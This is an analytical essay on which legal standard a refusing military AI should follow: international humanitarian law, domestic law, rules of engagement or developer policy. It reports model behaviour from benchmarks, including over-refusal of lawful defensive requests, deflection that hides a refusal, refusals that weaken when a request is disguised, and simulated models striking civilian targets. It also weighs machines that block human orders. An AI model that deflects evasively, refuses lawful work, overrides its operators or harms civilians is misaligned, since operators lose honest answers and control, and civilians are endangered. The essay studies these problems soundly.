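# Which legal standard a refusing military AI should encode

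## What refusal by a military AI is, and the four standards it could follow

A military AI is software that armed forces use for intelligence analysis, targeting, planning or the control of weapons, and it refuses when it declines an order or request. A system that can refuse needs a refusal standard, which is the body of rules it uses to decide whether to decline an order. The four candidates are international humanitarian law (IHL), the treaty and customary law that governs conduct in armed conflict; the domestic law of the state that uses the system; the rules of engagement (ROE) that a military authority issues to its forces; and the policy of the company that built the model.

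Suppose an operator in a drone team asks a military AI to plan a strike on a specific building in a town, giving as the reason that an enemy command post occupies the upper floor. The system may produce the plan, or it may refuse openly, so that the operator knows no plan is coming. It may deflect, for example by replying with general remarks on targeting doctrine, without producing the plan or saying that it has declined. It may give a warning, supplying the plan with a note that a clinic stands next door. It may also refer the request, neither complying nor refusing but holding it for a named human, such as the unit's legal adviser.

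Deflection should be counted separately from open refusal, because an operator short of time may mistake an evasive answer for the best one available. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) separated the two in tests of 31 public models and three military ones, using questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Open refusal ran as high as 98.2 percent, and deflection ranged from zero to 21.3 percent. On another benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), refusals were rare (one model, Qwen 3 Next 80B, declined nine questions, or 1.7 percent), but they tended to cluster in the highest-stakes questions, about whom forces may engage and how they may treat detainees. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between the two results, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests were tested.

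Declining a lawful request is a false refusal, and complying with an unlawful one is a missed refusal. In procurement, a buyer who asks only for a low refusal rate can get it by accepting more missed refusals. The Intercept (2026) reported on Pentagon paperwork that sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's technology without describing the requests.

### Where a refusal sits and which task it stops

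Engineers and lawyers can put a refusal in four places. The deepest is the model's training, in which the developer adjusts its parameters until it tends to decline certain requests. Nobody can then read the rule by inspecting the model. Schieman argues that a machine that learns rules implicitly would at best learn something closely resembling the ban on intentionally targeting civilians, and that its users could never be confident it had learned the ban itself. Evidence from cyber defence supports this worry. *Defensive Refusal Bias* drew on 2,390 examples from a US collegiate competition and found that models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Models also refused more often when users said they had authority for the task. It is not known whether targeting models behave the same way, but if they do,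 an operator who adds that the commander has approved the strike could make a false refusal more likely.

System instructions are the text a model receives before the operator's request. A military unit could use them to require referral of every strike within a set distance of a hospital. Officers can read and rewrite these instructions in minutes, but the model only tends to follow them. A separate filter is a second program that screens requests or outputs, for instance by comparing coordinates with a no-strike list. It works the same way with any model, but catches only what its builders foresaw. A contract gives the company grounds to object or withdraw its service if it learns of a prohibited use, but cannot block a request when it is made.

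Where a rule is placed in an AI system does not determine which standard it comes from. A military can write its rules of engagement into system instructions, and a developer can try to train international humanitarian law into a model.

A system might also refuse tasks other than planning a strike. The first is analysis, such as summarizing drone video to show who enters the building. Next is target nomination, which means proposing that the building go on a list of targets. Planning then settles the weapon, the angle and the hour, and weapon release applies the force. Refusing at the analysis stage can backfire, because a force finds out that civilians live in the building by watching it. Release is the last point at which refusing can help, and a refusal then leaves humans little time to judge whether the machine is right. Release by machine is already a practical matter. The political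 scientist Michael Horowitz points out in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

A system's task can also change. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes how Project Maven, a US military system, began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after its operators experimented with it. A refusal rule written for video analysis might not cover targeting.

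### The argument that robots should refuse

Grimal and Pollard posed roughly this question in 2021 in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. They ask whether an "embodied artificial intelligence" should refuse a human order, and they list separate grounds on which it might: the order is manifestly unlawful, it otherwise breaches IHL, it breaches national ROE, or it is immoral or unethical. They do not list limits set by a manufacturer. Their list also mixes two kinds of grounds, since manifest illegality describes how plain a violation is, while the others name the rules violated.

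Their case starts from three principles of IHL, taken from Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. For the operator's building, the question is whether it really houses a command post. Proportionality, in Article 57, forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A real command post can therefore still be an unlawful target if too many people live beneath it. Precautions, also in Article 57, require constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons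 and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

Grimal and Pollard argue that if a machine can check a target better than humans can, a commander will sometimes have to use it, because not using it would leave a feasible precaution untaken. They argue that a machine that can make those checks must also be able to refuse. They compare this ability to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which overrides a pilot's error, though they concede in a note that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max. A machine has no career to protect and no fear of a court martial, two of the pressures that make soldiers hesitate to disobey.

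Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a constitutional reason for the same concern in an interview quoted by Salon (2026). He said that constitutional protections in the military depend on humans who would, one hopes, disobey illegal orders. Replacing those soldiers with drones that always comply would remove that check.

Grimal and Pollard propose a test in stages. The system first authenticates the order, then continuously checks distinction, proportionality and precautions, and finally compares the order with custom, applicable treaties and national military manuals, including rules of engagement. Failure at any stage leads to one of three responses. In "passive refusal", the system informs the person who gave the order and allows a similar order, which comes close to a warning. "Active refusal" rejects the order but lets the human issue a similar one. "Preventative refusal"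 rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future. Morality, the last of their original grounds, enters only through the manuals, because they judge human dignity too undefined to program. For a nuclear launch, their most extreme case, they choose passive refusal so that the decision stays with humans.

The proposal relies heavily on machines that do not exist. It assumes that a system can compute proportionality by assigning values to people and objects. Assaad and Dorsey think it is arguably not possible to build safeguards for proportionality into system architectures, and they report that designers rarely do so. The article's own flow chart shows how easily errors can enter when the legal test is turned into steps for a machine. The chart has the system check whether "the value of the target" is excessive in relation to the military advantage and refuse the order if the answer is no.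 The treaty test compares expected civilian harm with that advantage, and an answer of no makes the attack permissible. Grimal and Pollard state the rule correctly in their text, but a machine built from the chart would refuse proportionate attacks.

Another objection would apply even to a machine that got the law right. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel defines agentic refusal as a computerised system's autonomous rejection of an instruction, or deviation from it, to stay aligned with a higher goal. He accepts that such a system may stop unlawful strikes, but argues that a person whom a machine stops from breaking the law has not followed it, because that person has lost the capacity to choose compliance. He calls the result, which is neither compliance nor violation, "some third thing". This objection has force against preventative refusal, but much less against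 a warning or a referral, which alert a person to the legal problem and let them decide.

### The duty stays with people and states

Holland Michel's point matters because the law places no duty on the machine. Antonio Coco explains in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that the prevailing view among states is that existing international law is technologically neutral, so the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whether a human or an AI-enabled system carries out the conduct. Those rules are still addressed to human beings and their institutions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the governmental experts who discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems at the United Nations in Geneva, provides that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that responsibility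 cannot pass to machines. The experts have reached only provisional consensus on that wording.

A machine "refuses" when it withholds a plan under conditions that people built into it. A commander who receives a plan from it still has to verify the target. The draft would have states ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, that operators can deactivate the weapon in time, and that the weapon is used only within a defined perimeter. It does not require that a weapon be able to decline an order. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal force undecided. For now, a state that wants a refusing machine has to choose the standard itself.

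### Who writes each standard, who can change it, and whom it binds

States make IHL by concluding treaties and through practice they accept as law. No single government can amend it. It binds every party to a conflict and the individuals who fight, and customary IHL also binds states that have not joined a given treaty. The United States, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the rules on proportionality and precautions as custom that binds all states.

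Domestic law consists of a state's constitution, statutes, regulations and binding executive legal opinions. The state's institutions can change it, some of them quickly. It binds the state's officials and soldiers and the companies under its jurisdiction. It also governs when a soldier may disobey, and states differ on this. Walker-Munro notes in *Superior Orders* that Australia's rule is in the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982. Grimal and Pollard expect such differences to reappear as a national bias in how machines are programmed.

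ROE are directives from a military authority stating when, where and how its forces may use force. They bind the forces under that authority's command, and the authority can revise them, even during an operation. ROE cannot permit what IHL prohibits, but they often forbid strikes that IHL would allow, for instance to avoid alienating the local population.

Developer policy is the set of limits on use that the company imposes through contract terms, training or filters. The company can retrain a model or change its filters on its own, but it needs the customer's agreement to amend a signed contract. The contract binds the company and the customer, while trained limits affect every operator, even one who has not read the policy. Critics such as The Wire object that a private firm is encoding a judgement about permissible force that states have historically made. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash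 Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) recounts that the US Department of Defense has demanded "any lawful use" in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Four choices behind every refusal

A designer has to make four choices. The first is which source the standard comes from. The second is whose interpretation of terms such as "feasible" or "excessive" the system uses. The third is how sure the system must be of a violation before it acts, a question that the rule on manifestly unlawful orders addresses for human soldiers. The fourth is whether the system responds with refusal, warning or referral.

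In the building example, two systems that both take IHL as their source could respond differently if the available data put the chance that a family is living on the ground floor at 40 percent. The first system's designers treat the checks already made as all that was feasible and have set it to refuse only when a violation is almost certain, so it delivers the plan. The second system's designers read "feasible" to include another hour of observation whenever nothing urgent forbids it, and they have set substantial doubt as enough to trigger a referral, so it holds the request and contacts the legal adviser.

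## International humanitarian law as the standard

IHL has the widest reach of the four candidates. The case for encoding it has three premises: it binds every party to a conflict, much of it is customary, and no commander can waive it. If all three hold, a machine built on IHL would meet the same minimum standard whichever force operated it. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers), presented at the COINE workshop in 2022, gives a similar reason for its targeting system design. It calls the legal requirements "universal and non-derogable" and leaves each military to add its own policies on top.

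### How far the premises hold

Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and Article 3, which appears in all four, also binds organised armed groups in civil wars. The first premise is therefore true, but it does not imply that every party has the same rules.

Additional Protocol I, the source of the targeting rules, applies mainly to wars between states. More than 170 states are parties to it, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not. Whether a state is a party matters if an operator asks for a strike on a dam. With narrow exceptions, Article 56 forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release forces that cause severe civilian losses. A state outside the Protocol can treat the same strike as an ordinary question of proportionality and precautions.

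Treaty membership also changes. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Refusing to plan an anti-personnel minefield for Finnish forces would have been correct in 2024, but could now mean refusing a lawful order.

Custom narrows these gaps. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists 161 customary rules. Kwik and colleagues based their design mainly on customary principles because they thought it highly unlikely that every state would join a special treaty on AI weapons. But custom has no single agreed text. In 2006 the US government objected to how the ICRC had proved its rules and disputed, for example, that custom bans methods of war expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. A designer can still answer the objection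 about treaties by giving every system the undisputed customary rules and a list of the treaties that bind the state using it. The lists are short and public, though somebody has to keep them current.

The premise about waiver is the strongest of the three. In Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, states undertake to respect the conventions "in all circumstances", and one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. A commander can invoke military necessity only where the text of a rule allows it. However, commanders supply many of the facts and value judgments that the rules depend on. For example, a commander can change the result of a proportionality assessment, without waiving the rule, by describing the target as more important.

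States also read shared rules differently. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires a party to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained this presumption. Since an update in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A machine built on the earlier edition would have resolved doubtful cases differently, although no treaty had changed.

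States and experts disagree about who must make the legal assessment. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) found that some see IHL as concerned only with effects, so that any mix of humans and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful, while others believe it also requires human evaluations and judgements. A refusal causes little trouble on either view, since a machine that withholds a plan applies no force. The risk comes when the machine does not refuse and an officer treats the lack of a refusal as the legal assessment. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents based on language models are incompatible with the human judgement that lethal decisions require, because their capacity for initiative and interpretation leaves that judgement with little effect.

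The best reply to the objection about readings is that the system should refuse outright only when conduct is unlawful under every serious reading, and should refer other cases to a human. This works for the clearest cases, but somebody still has to choose a reading for the others, and in practice that will usually be the state that operates the system.

### Outside armed conflict, and the lawfulness of the war

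IHL applies only in armed conflict. In *Tadić* (1995), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, or when there is protracted violence between a government and organised armed groups or between such groups. Below that level, human rights law and the rules of policing apply. The UN's *Basic Principles* on the use of force by police (1990) allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

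Suppose the drone team from the earlier example moves to border patrol, and the operator asks for a strike on a truck carrying armed smugglers. A machine that encodes only IHL can wrongly fail to refuse in two ways. It may find no rule that applies and comply by default, or it may misclassify the situation as an armed conflict and treat the smugglers as enemy fighters.

A designer can add a first check in which a named lawyer tells the system whether an armed conflict exists and who the parties are. But governments contest that classification, and a government that wants to use force has a reason to find that a conflict exists. The check also helps only if the system has other rules to apply when there is no armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva under a UN General Assembly resolution, makes recommendations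 for complying with both IHL and human rights law. IHL alone is an incomplete standard for any system that might serve police or border forces as well as armies.

IHL also does not settle whether a state may lawfully fight. That question falls under the UN Charter, and IHL applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the US aim of regime change in Iran itself violated international law. This is one side's argument, but even if it is right, a machine that follows IHL would still have planned a strike on an Iranian missile site.

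Defenders of IHL can reply that the separation is deliberate. If everything soldiers on the unlawful side did were illegal, they would have less reason to spare civilians. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court also confines the crime of aggression to people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action. Criminal law therefore does not require a drone team to judge whether the war is lawful, and on this argument a machine that helps the team need not judge it either. The reply is much weaker for a system that helps a head of government plan the opening of a war, because the crime of aggression covers that user.

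### Which rules a machine can check

How far a machine can encode IHL depends on the rule. Some rules are absolute prohibitions, some depend on how the facts are classified, and others require judgements on which reasonable people differ.

Article 40 of Additional Protocol I absolutely forbids anyone to order that there shall be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter. If the operator adds to the request for a strike on the command post that troops should kill anyone who comes out with raised hands, the machine can identify the violation from little more than the words of the order. It has to understand slang and distinguish a real order from a question in a training course, but it doesn't have to estimate military advantage, since no advantage could make the order lawful. The ban on attacking the wounded is just as absolute, but a machine needs more information to apply it. It must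 also determine that a particular fighter is wounded and has stopped fighting, which may be hard to see on drone video.

Whether someone is a combatant or a civilian depends on the facts about that person. Among a dozen people who enter the building in one morning, a soldier who operates the radio is a lawful target and a civilian who delivers bread is not. To tell them apart, the machine would need to know what they wear and carry and whether they belong to the armed forces. It would also need to know what they do inside, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. It would need to know how old and reliable each report is, and what to do when the reports leave doubt.

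Recent models are good at a simpler version of this task. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol in a simulated air defence with intruders, birds and civilian drones. When the model acted as commander, it sent a defender after a bird or civilian drone in only two of the 361 decision rounds in which it saw one. In another setup, where it could cancel a pursuit by setting its value to zero, it cancelled the pursuits of all the birds and 91 percent of the civilian drones. Birds and civilian drones look different from intruders, whereas a civilian and a fighter out of uniform may look the same. An enemy also has a reason to imitate whatever the machine spares. The paper simulated this too, by showing the model intruders in the form of a flapping-wing drone built from a preserved bird.

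Proportionality requires judgement because IHL sets no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military advantage. Suppose the machine has correctly established that the command post is real and that nine civilians live below it. It must then estimate the deaths, injuries and damage that each available weapon would cause at each possible hour, estimate how much losing the post would hurt the enemy, and have a way to weigh one against the other. To apply the rule on feasible precautions, it would also need a list of the alternatives, including how long each would take and how much risk each would pose to its own side.

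Lawyers often test judgements about excessive harm by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared language models with people on 25 legal questions about reasonableness, none of them about war. The models' answers were roughly in line with human answers but varied far less. On a question about immigrant detention, the model's response was higher than the human's in about 94 percent of paired comparisons. If the same holds for judgements about excessive harm, a force that uses one model everywhere would replace its commanders' range of views with a single view, and any bias in that view would recur in every strike.

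Knowing the rule on proportionality is also much easier than applying it. In a sample question from *ARMOR 2025*, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and the military advantage is "significant". The correct option restates the rule that the harm must not be excessive, so the model can answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Average scores on the benchmark ranged from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Even in this format, the models did worse at resolving ambiguity and applying proportionality under uncertainty than at identifying facts in the scenario.

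A system could therefore refuse with some confidence an order to deny quarter, while most proportionality questions are better referred. Questions of classification fall in between, and the right response depends on how good the information is.

### A design from 2022

Kwik and colleagues tried to fit all of these rules into one system. They started from the cycle that US and NATO forces use to choose targets. A commander analyses the goal, develops possible targets, compares the available weapons, assigns weapons to targets, carries out the attack and assesses the result. They placed each legal test at the point where a commander would apply it. For example, the system verifies that a target is military during target development and tests proportionality when it compares weapons. Between assigning weapons and firing, it repeats the earlier tests and cancels the attack if an assumption no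 longer holds.

The machine itself would work in six steps:

1. The commander's goals enter the system as minimum levels of military advantage.
2. From intelligence about the situation, the system generates possible decisions, each of which combines a target, a weapon and a method of delivery.
3. It predicts the possible results of each decision and how probable they are.
4. A function trained on results that human annotators have scored gives each result a value for military advantage and a value for harm to civilians. The system weights these values by probability to get expected values.
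5. Filters written as explicit rules remove every decision that breaches a treaty, falls short of the commander's goals or fails one of three tests for civilian harm.
6. The system ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage.

The three tests for civilian harm use two quantities, the expected incidental harm IH and the expected military advantage MA. The proportionality test treats a decision as lawful if IH/MA ≤ p, where p is the threshold above which harm becomes excessive. Suppose p is 0.5, the harm is 6 and the advantage is 10. The ratio is 0.6, so the system rejects the strike. If a change in the commander's goals raises the advantage to 12, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the system allows the strike, although the expected harm to civilians is the same. Kwik and colleagues do not propose a value for p. Whoever sets p and the scale of advantage decides how many civilian deaths are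 acceptable, without anyone formally waiving the rule.

The test for minimising harm selects the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which is not always the decision with the least harm. A large bomb with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 3 has a ratio of 0.30. A smaller bomb with an advantage of 6 and a harm of 2 has a ratio of 0.33, so the system picks the large one. Under Article 57, the commander must instead ask whether using the smaller bomb is feasible, which it may well be.

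The last test covers the choice between two targets. When they offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians less, and the formula does so. In every other case it selects the second target, even if attacking that target would bring less advantage and cause more harm. An engineer could correct these drafting errors, and Grimal and Pollard's flow chart contained a similar one. But the errors show that lawyers would have to check the code as well as the principle behind it.

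The design explicitly allows the system to "deny its own use" if its deployment would be unnecessarily injurious or inherently indiscriminate, or if a treaty prohibits it. The designers added this safeguard in case an unlawful weapon got past legal review. The filters can have the same effect, because the system has no plan to offer if no decision passes them.

Separating the learned parts from the rules makes refusals easier to challenge, because an officer could see that the proportionality test had rejected a plan. The officer still could not see why a neural network had valued the harm at 6. Kwik and colleagues accept this because IHL already leaves such valuations to a commander's subjective assessment, but a commander can answer questions about that assessment. The design also gives great influence to the people who hire the annotators, since a company that trained this scoring function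 would be settling part of the law. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states which want military AI to be "lawful by design" may come to rely too heavily on industry.

Kwik and colleagues proposed the design in a position paper and did not build or test it. They concede that it may remain very difficult for a machine to distinguish combatants from civilians, and they expect easier tasks, such as distinguishing military aircraft from civilian ones, to become feasible first.

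### How language models have performed

Language models can now draft military plans from a written request, but they have no separate legal filters unless someone adds them. They do best when the request is plainly unlawful. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tested how eight models answered requests that explicitly sought violations of IHL. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the 322 prompts included requests for advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons, and the models refused them at high rates. Some refusals cited the relevant rule and others were curt. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns that such refusals are fragile and may not persist over a long exchange or when a user disguises the request.

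*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined what models do when nobody asks for anything unlawful. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, which newer models have since replaced. In each simulation, a single model played six invented nations in an air conflict over 14 turns. Each nation chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, including diplomacy and strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. A separate program summarised the results for the next turn. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

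Drinkall used four metrics. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and the dual-use target rate is the same for dual-use targets. The other two assign each civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty value, based on the average of three historical attacks. A bridge counts as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210. The third metric is the mean value of the strikes a model chose, which measures the harm it typically accepted. The fourth takes the most harmful strike in each simulation and averages these across simulations.

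LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 66.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 percent. Their civilian target rates were 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90, respectively. Their dual-use rates were much higher, between 14.77 and 17.43, and did not differ significantly between the models. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which a test with single questions would not show.

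The breach rates are per simulation. Six nations taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns can make 252 choices, so if they used them all, LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target about 1.4 percent of the time. That is still a serious rate for a system that might nominate hundreds of targets. The labels are also cruder than the law. Drinkall counts every commercial airport as civilian, but a real one can become a lawful target if enemy aircraft use it. The result is strongest for refugee camps and hospitals, where a lawful reason to strike is much harder to imagine.

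*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder legal questions. Its 136 scenarios are drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and include problems such as human shields and military positions next to protected buildings. Each model had to draft a course of action. The compliance score is the share of legally constrained decisions in which the model's plan was lawful, and the identification score is the share of applicable constraints that the model mentioned.

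| Model | Compliance (%) | Scenarios refused (%) | Constraints identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0 | 8.1 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5 | 18.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 10.3 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2 | 4.4 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0 | 2.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6 | 5.1 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 | 0.7 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 | 1.5 | 28.7 |
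| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0 | 1.5 | 25.4 |

Models that identified more constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to identify a rule. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, strikes on protected sites 27 percent, and restricted weapons 11 percent. This broadly fits the division between rules that require judgement and more absolute ones, although the smallest models sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

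Refusal was a poor guide to legality. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with international humanitarian law (IHL) less often. The three commercial models refused the scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, where the violence and the legal problems were comparable. A refusal standard based on IHL would treat the two regions alike.

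Practical conditions also changed the scores. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16-bit to 4-bit precision, as an army might do to run it on a small device in the field, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest instructing a model to list three critical IHL constraints before it recommends anything, which would take very little effort. When the researchers removed more than 40 percent of the information, models tended to rely on simple measures such as troop numbers and did not ask for clarification, which suggests they could struggle to meet the duty to verify targets.

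GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both tested and used as judges, which weakens the scoring. They judged with checklists written by three experts in military law. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9 percent of the time on average, so differences of three or four points between the leading models mean little. Without the checklists, agreement fell to 71.1 percent. The improvement with checklists supports Kwik and colleagues' proposal to write IHL out as explicit steps, but a checklist for proportionality also commits the machine to the interpretation of whoever wrote it.

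Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones. The tests published since then do not establish how well the current leading models comply with IHL. *ARMOR 2025* appeared in May 2026 but used mostly older or smaller models, and the air-defence simulation with GPT-6.1 Sol did not test legal rules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of its war games. GPT-5.2 sometimes limited its strikes to military targets and avoided population centres, but the study measured escalation, not compliance with IHL. A military that wants a current model to follow IHL will therefore probably have to test the model's compliance itself.

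## Domestic law and the "any lawful use" clause

A strike can comply with IHL and still break the law of the state that carries it out. Domestic law determines who may order the use of force, whom the state may put under surveillance and what its troops may do at home, and IHL leaves most of this to each state. A machine that follows domestic law would therefore refuse some requests that a machine following IHL would allow. It would also allow some that it should refuse, because states enact IHL unevenly and governments often interpret it for themselves.

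### What domestic law adds

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days (90 at most) unless Congress authorises the operation. If the drone team's operator asks for the strike on the command post on the 100th day of an operation that Congress never authorised, a machine that checks only distinction, proportionality and precautions may find no reason to refuse. Applying US law as well would give it one, whatever the target, because the operation has passed the time limit.

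Other US laws protect people inside the country. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires an order from a special court before the government wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Military criminal law punishes soldiers both for disobeying lawful orders and for killing unlawfully.

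Some of these rules are easier for a machine to check than proportionality because they depend on documents. A system asked to monitor a phone in Ohio can request the court order and wait until someone supplies it. The system does not need to estimate anything, though it cannot tell whether the judge who signed the order was misled.

Germany draws several of these lines in different places. Its Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994 that armed deployments abroad need parliament's approval, in principle before they start. In 2006 the same court struck down a statute that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because killing the innocent passengers would violate their dignity and right to life. US leaders had authorised such a shootdown on 11 September 2001. A system asked in peacetime to plan one would have to refuse in Germany but could comply in the United States.

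German law also gives soldiers more room to refuse. They must disobey an order that would make them commit a crime and may disobey one that violates human dignity. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court sided with Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to keep working on military software because he feared it would support the war in Iraq.

### How IHL becomes domestic law

The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some have no force in domestic courts until Congress passes an implementing statute. Congress made parts of the Geneva Conventions enforceable through the War Crimes Act of 1996. The act had covered every violation of common Article 3 until Congress narrowed it in 2006 to a list of grave offences. Some humiliating treatment of detainees therefore still breaches Article 3 but is no longer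 a crime under the act. The act also excludes collateral damage from its offence of murder, and it has no offence of disproportionate attack.

Proportionality applies to US forces mainly through customary law, the *Law of War Manual* and a department directive that requires compliance with the law of war in every armed conflict. The department can rewrite the manual and the directive without Congress's approval. In Germany, the general rules of international law rank above ordinary statutes, and a 2002 code makes a disproportionate attack a crime if the attacker is certain it will cause excessive harm. In the case of the nine civilians below the command post, a machine built only on German criminal statutes would therefore have an offence to apply, although one that is hard to prove, while a machine built only on American criminal statutes would not.

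A state that has not enacted a treaty rule into domestic law is still bound by it toward other states, because the law of treaties does not let a government use its own statutes as an excuse. But a machine that treats "lawful" as "lawful under domestic law" will miss the rule. A machine that relies on the executive's interpretation will also miss protections when the executive reads a rule narrowly. In February 2002, President George W. Bush determined that common Article 3 did not protect al-Qaeda detainees. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* in June 2006. For more than four years, a machine that followed the government's view would have approved requests that Article 3 forbids.

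### When the executive settles the question

*Hamdan* is unusual because the question reached a court. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) points out that many legal rules binding the US executive are unlikely to come before a judge. Some concern secret programmes, breaking others harms nobody who has the right to sue, and courts often leave questions about war to the elected branches. When no court rules, the executive's own lawyers decide what the law requires. The president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, but usually delegates this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). An executive order of February 2025 made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general controlling for all executive branch employees.

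The best-known example is an OLC opinion of August 2002 on the statute against torture. It limited physical torture to pain as intense as that of organ failure or death, and the CIA relied on the office's advice when it waterboarded prisoners. No court had ruled on the opinion when OLC withdrew it in 2004. In January 2009, President Barack Obama barred interrogators from relying on the Justice Department's interrogation opinions of the previous seven years. Later that year, the attorney general said he would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith within the office's guidance, so the opinion protected them even after the government had disowned it. The statute did not change during this period, but a machine that took its definition of "torture" from the executive would have changed its refusals at least twice.

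OLC has used the same power to support military strikes on suspected drug boats. Other offices also settle legal questions in practice. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office, in a memo made public in 2021, that it did not think the ruling required a warrant to buy similar data from a broker. In 2011 OLC and the Pentagon's top lawyer thought that US air operations over Libya counted as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. Obama sided with other lawyers who disagreed, and the operations continued past the resolution's 60-day limit.

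The government can also give troops an interpretation of the law without publishing an opinion. When the administration sent troops to Los Angeles in 2025, their training materials listed 12 law-enforcement activities that the Posse Comitatus Act forbids. That September, a federal judge found that superiors had later told the troops that a "constitutional exception" allowed four of them, including crowd control and traffic control. The judge ruled that the government had broken the act, and the government appealed. An AI system would have refused to plan a traffic checkpoint if it followed the training materials, but not if it followed the later instruction.

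### What "any lawful use" permits

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, set its policy on AI contracts in a strategy memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Talks with Anthropic broke down over this demand.

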